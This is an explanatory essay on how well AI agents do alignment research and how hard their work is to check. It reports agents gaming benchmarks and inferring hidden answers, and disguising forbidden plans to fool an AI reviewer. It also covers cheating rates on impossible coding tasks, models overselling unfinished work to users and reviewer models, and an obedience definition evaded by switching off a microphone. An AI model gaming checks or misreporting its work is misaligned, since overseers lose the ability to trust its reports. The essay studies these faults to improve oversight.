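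The score on each benchmark measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training closed. If training raises a model from 0.6 to 0.9, it closes (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 75%, of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero overall, though its ordinary average would be 53%. This makes it hard for an agent to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark.

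According to Chen and colleagues, the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy and 39% for confident answers where the model should have expressed uncertainty.

These gains extended beyond the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark unknown to the agents. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. An AI auditor, which invents new scenarios and talks to the model for several turns, also found less of the fault in almost every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged these audits, so its biases could have affected the results, but it would be surprising if all three kinds of test were wrong in the same direction.

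For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, for instance, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't an equal contest. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points too high. Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid people $150 an hour, so a company could afford far more attempts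 by agents.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. This is closer to the plan of having each generation of AI help align the next. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only those ten faults. If nobody has built a test for a fault, an agent has no score to improve.

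### What the checks let through

The agents' methods also had to pass a capability check, which rejected any that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. The reported methods all passed, but Chen and colleagues disclose in an appendix that instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five.

These drops passed the check because it used only 200 prompts, too few to reliably distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. But all ten scores fell, which would happen only about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) if training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall. That calculation treats the cases as independent, and they weren't fully independent because they shared the same prompts. Still, the training probably did make most of these models worse at following instructions.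 Someone who reviewed one method at a time would have missed this pattern because each result was acceptable on its own.

Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In eight attempts, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewing it would approve it. None of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported as a success.

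The 2.4% is a rate of detected cheating. If the monitoring caught only half the cheating, the true rate would be about 5%. Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on each suspicious case. The agents were based on the same model, so it might share their blind spots.

### A metric that the agents learned to game

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had more trouble with cheating. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The problem imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

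The agents were trying to raise a number called the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the strong model does as well as it would after training on the correct answers. For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, for a score of 0.75.

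The main task was to predict which of two chat responses is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Part of that result may come from the scoring. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on the test. Some also raised their scores without solving the problem, by exploiting patterns in the data that gave away the answers, selecting lucky runs and working out some of the hidden answers from the scores they received. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

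Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

So a score of 0.97 overstates what a developer would have gained by adopting the method. The researchers found this out because they could test the idea on new data with known answers. They also say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have. But they expect the ideas to become harder to verify if developers keep optimising agents only for results.

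### Two open-ended questions

In both of these experiments, people had already decided what counted as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of that decision to the agents. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review what it wrote. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

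One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Only the first is clearly alignment research.

Each agent, again based on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to powerful processors. The agents read the literature, fixed faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed human help with only a few things, such as repairing a bug in the agent software. They did not get stuck in a loop of errors, although most of the colleagues whom Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected them to.

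The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the personality paper got 2 and the other got 1.

The agent working on tables was supposed to design a detector that used the model's internal workings. It tried six approaches and abandoned them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that such a detector couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tested don't work, so the experiments were probably right, but the conclusion went far beyond them. The agent in the imaginary honesty study made the same mistake when it based a claim about honesty in general on a good score on a thousand questions.

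The other agent trained models to be more cheerful, formal or verbose, among other traits, and measured the effect mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this could be circular, because a model trained on text full of cheerful words will use more of them whether or not anything else about it has changed.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The study's core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent found a more realistic dataset. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

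Opus 4.8 was also the model in the benchmark experiment, where it beat the ideas of experienced researchers. A program scored each attempt in that experiment, but the model had no such program when it produced the papers that experts rejected. The standards also differed, since improving a small model's score is easier than writing a good conference paper. But we would expect this result if much of the success in the benchmark experiment came from the scoring program.

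### Whether an outsider would have seen the faults

Some faults were obvious. Both papers were hard to read and exceeded the conference's page limit, and the personality paper had no charts of its results in the main text. Careful readers from another field could also have noticed that six failed attempts don't show that something is impossible, or asked why counting cheerful words should measure cheerfulness.

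Other faults took specialist knowledge to spot, and an outsider could easily have missed them. Nguyen recognised the detector the paper recommended as either an existing method or part of another. He also knew that the code for a competing method was public, so the agent could have tested its detector against that code instead of its own approximate version. Africa knew that the harmful behaviour the other agent had failed to produce is difficult to produce at all, so the agent's failure might simply reflect a small dataset.

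AI reviewers noticed more than a typical outsider would. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper objected that a negative result on six hand-designed measures "does not establish no advantage" and questioned the word lists. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

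This is some evidence that AI review could increase the share of errors caught in alignment research. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have accepted a good one.

The agents don't seem to have hidden anything. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to tell a better story, and Nguyen praised the honest account of limitations in his paper. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. The count includes only cases that people later found in the logs, so the number that everyone missed is unknown.

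The papers had obvious faults that put readers on guard, which makes them less dangerous than slop in the strict sense. A later model might write clearly and keep to the page limit but still make the same mistakes about evidence. Those mistakes are less visible, so fewer readers would be able to catch them.

### Conduct on difficult tasks

A model can also mislead reviewers about what it has done. Developers report some tests of this in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Opus 4.7's 45% cheating rate on impossible coding tasks comes from one of Anthropic's system cards. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results for five models, and *Reward Hacking* gives matching figures for one of them, Claude Mythos Preview.

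| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.5 by default, but much less often when its instructions forbade cheating. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each model had made 40 attempts. If so, the default rates of 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts, and the table is weak evidence that any of these models is more honest by default than another. Opus 4.7's drop from cheating in 18 attempts to cheating in 5 is harder to explain by chance.

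A person can forbid cheating on a coding test because everyone knows what it would look like, but an instruction against drawing too strong a conclusion from six experiments is harder to write. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ignored even simple rules about length and how long to explore before writing.

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 is more reassuring about some kinds of misconduct. Anthropic reports that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Its monitoring found no *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. But it also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The best-case argument starts from this fault, which was still present in a model newer than any in the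 table.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a more worrying account of everyday use in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He wrote that models, mainly Opus 4.5 and 4.6, oversold their work on difficult tasks. They would skip the harder parts, then list at length what they had done, sometimes with checkmarks. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce and extend a published experiment, it often left out substantial parts without saying so in its summary.

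Greenblatt often used a separate copy of the AI as a reviewer, which helped. But misleading summaries sometimes fooled the reviewer, occasionally even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. He also found that the reviewer's opinion could be a poor guide to progress, because runs that cheated looked better despite accomplishing less.

In such cases, an error in the work also lowers the chance that review will find it. Suppose half of an agent's runs are honest, a fifth of the honest runs are bad, and all of the dishonest ones are. Then 100 runs include 10 bad honest runs and 50 bad dishonest ones. If reviewers reject 80% of the bad honest runs but only 30% of the dishonest ones, they catch 8 and 15 respectively, which is 23 of the 60 bad runs, or 38%. Testing the reviewers only on honest mistakes would have given a catch rate of 80%.

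Greenblatt observed that when he asked the model directly whether it had followed all of his instructions, it typically answered immediately that it hadn't. Asking may therefore be a simple remedy, but it works only when the instructions are specific enough for the model to identify what it skipped.

Greenblatt reports no error rates, and he acknowledges that he uses the models in an unusual way, giving them very large or difficult tasks and letting them run for a long time without supervision. Kirgis and colleagues also set long tasks and found little dishonesty, possibly because they used a newer model and told it to check its helpers' work. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year. But he expected similar problems to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking isn't much easier than doing the work.

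### Proofs about alignment

Alignment theory should be the easiest part of the field to compare with mathematics, because its results are often theorems. An AI can make the same mistakes in proving these theorems as in proving any others. For example, models gave Demski circular proofs.

Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and Lean can catch those that remain. The definitions are harder to check. Suppose a researcher defines an agent as obedient if it never acts against an instruction it has received. An AI designs an agent and proves that it meets this definition, and Lean verifies the proof. But the agent switches off its microphone, so it never receives an instruction.

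The researcher could add a rule that the agent must leave the microphone on, but the agent could then persuade its owner never to ask for anything difficult. Before each repair, someone has to think of another way an agent could meet the definition and still not be what people want. The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had a similar problem when they found that its formal theorem was too weak, but they at least had decades of work on what the theory should look like.

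Greenblatt also found the models least useful for conceptual work of this kind. He writes that they often seem to "barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. This is one person's impression of models from early 2026. A model that can't settle on a good definition might still help find flaws in a proposed one.

### How the evidence compares with mathematics

| Type of alignment work | Available check | Evidence of AI performance | Nearest mathematical counterpart |
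|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known fault | Benchmarks, including hidden ones, and audits | Chen and colleagues: gains on all ten faults, but worse instruction-following | Improving a record that a program can score |
| Raising a research metric | Comparison with hidden answers | Wen and colleagues: 0.97, against 0.23 for people, with some gaming and no clear gain on a production model | Problems with a known final answer |
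| Open-ended experiments | Expert review and repeated experiments | Kirgis and colleagues: good engineering, but experts rejected both papers | A long informal proof of a statement that the AI chose itself |
| Theorems about alignment | Lean or an expert for the proof, judgement for the definitions | Demski: circular proofs from older models | Research proofs like those in First Proof |
| Conceptual and strategic work | Argument between experts | Redwood Research: little apparent effort, no error rates | Choosing definitions and conjectures |
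| Overall safety assessment | No decisive check before deployment | None of these studies tested it | No close counterpart |

There is less evidence about work that is harder to check, partly because such work is also harder to study. The first row is based on 1,601 scored attempts, the third on two papers, and the fifth on one researcher's experience. A company that counted all the available results equally would therefore get a much more favorable impression of automated alignment research than one that looked only at the kinds of work where undetected errors are most likely.

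### Errors that come to light later

Nobody can count undetected errors directly, because counting an error requires detecting it. But people can recheck work they once accepted, using better methods.

Suppose reviewers examine 64 studies in January. They correctly reject 14 for serious errors and accept the other 50. By October the company has a stronger model to help with reviewing, and it finds serious errors in 6 of the 50. So at least 12% of the accepted studies had serious errors, and the January reviewers caught 14 of at least 20 flawed studies, a catch rate of at most 70%. If the October reviewers also missed some errors, the true catch rate was lower.

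The timing of discoveries gives a little more information about how many errors remain. If readers find 8 serious errors in the first month, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, and the number keeps halving, they will eventually find about 2 more. But the number could also be falling because readers have lost interest, and the estimate leaves out errors that no reader can recognise.

Reviewers can also learn from late discoveries what kinds of error they tend to miss. Wen and colleagues learned to look for the tricks that had surprised them, although the agents also came up with new ones. Greenblatt describes thinking that a project was going well and realising later that it wasn't. If researchers recorded when they first accepted such work, when they changed their minds and why, other people could estimate how long different kinds of error go unnoticed.

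Once Lean has accepted a mathematical proof and people agree that the formal statement is the right one, readers have little reason to keep looking for errors in it. Alignment studies never reach an equivalent point. If a company finds no new errors in last year's studies, it may have found them all, or a better reviewer might still find more.
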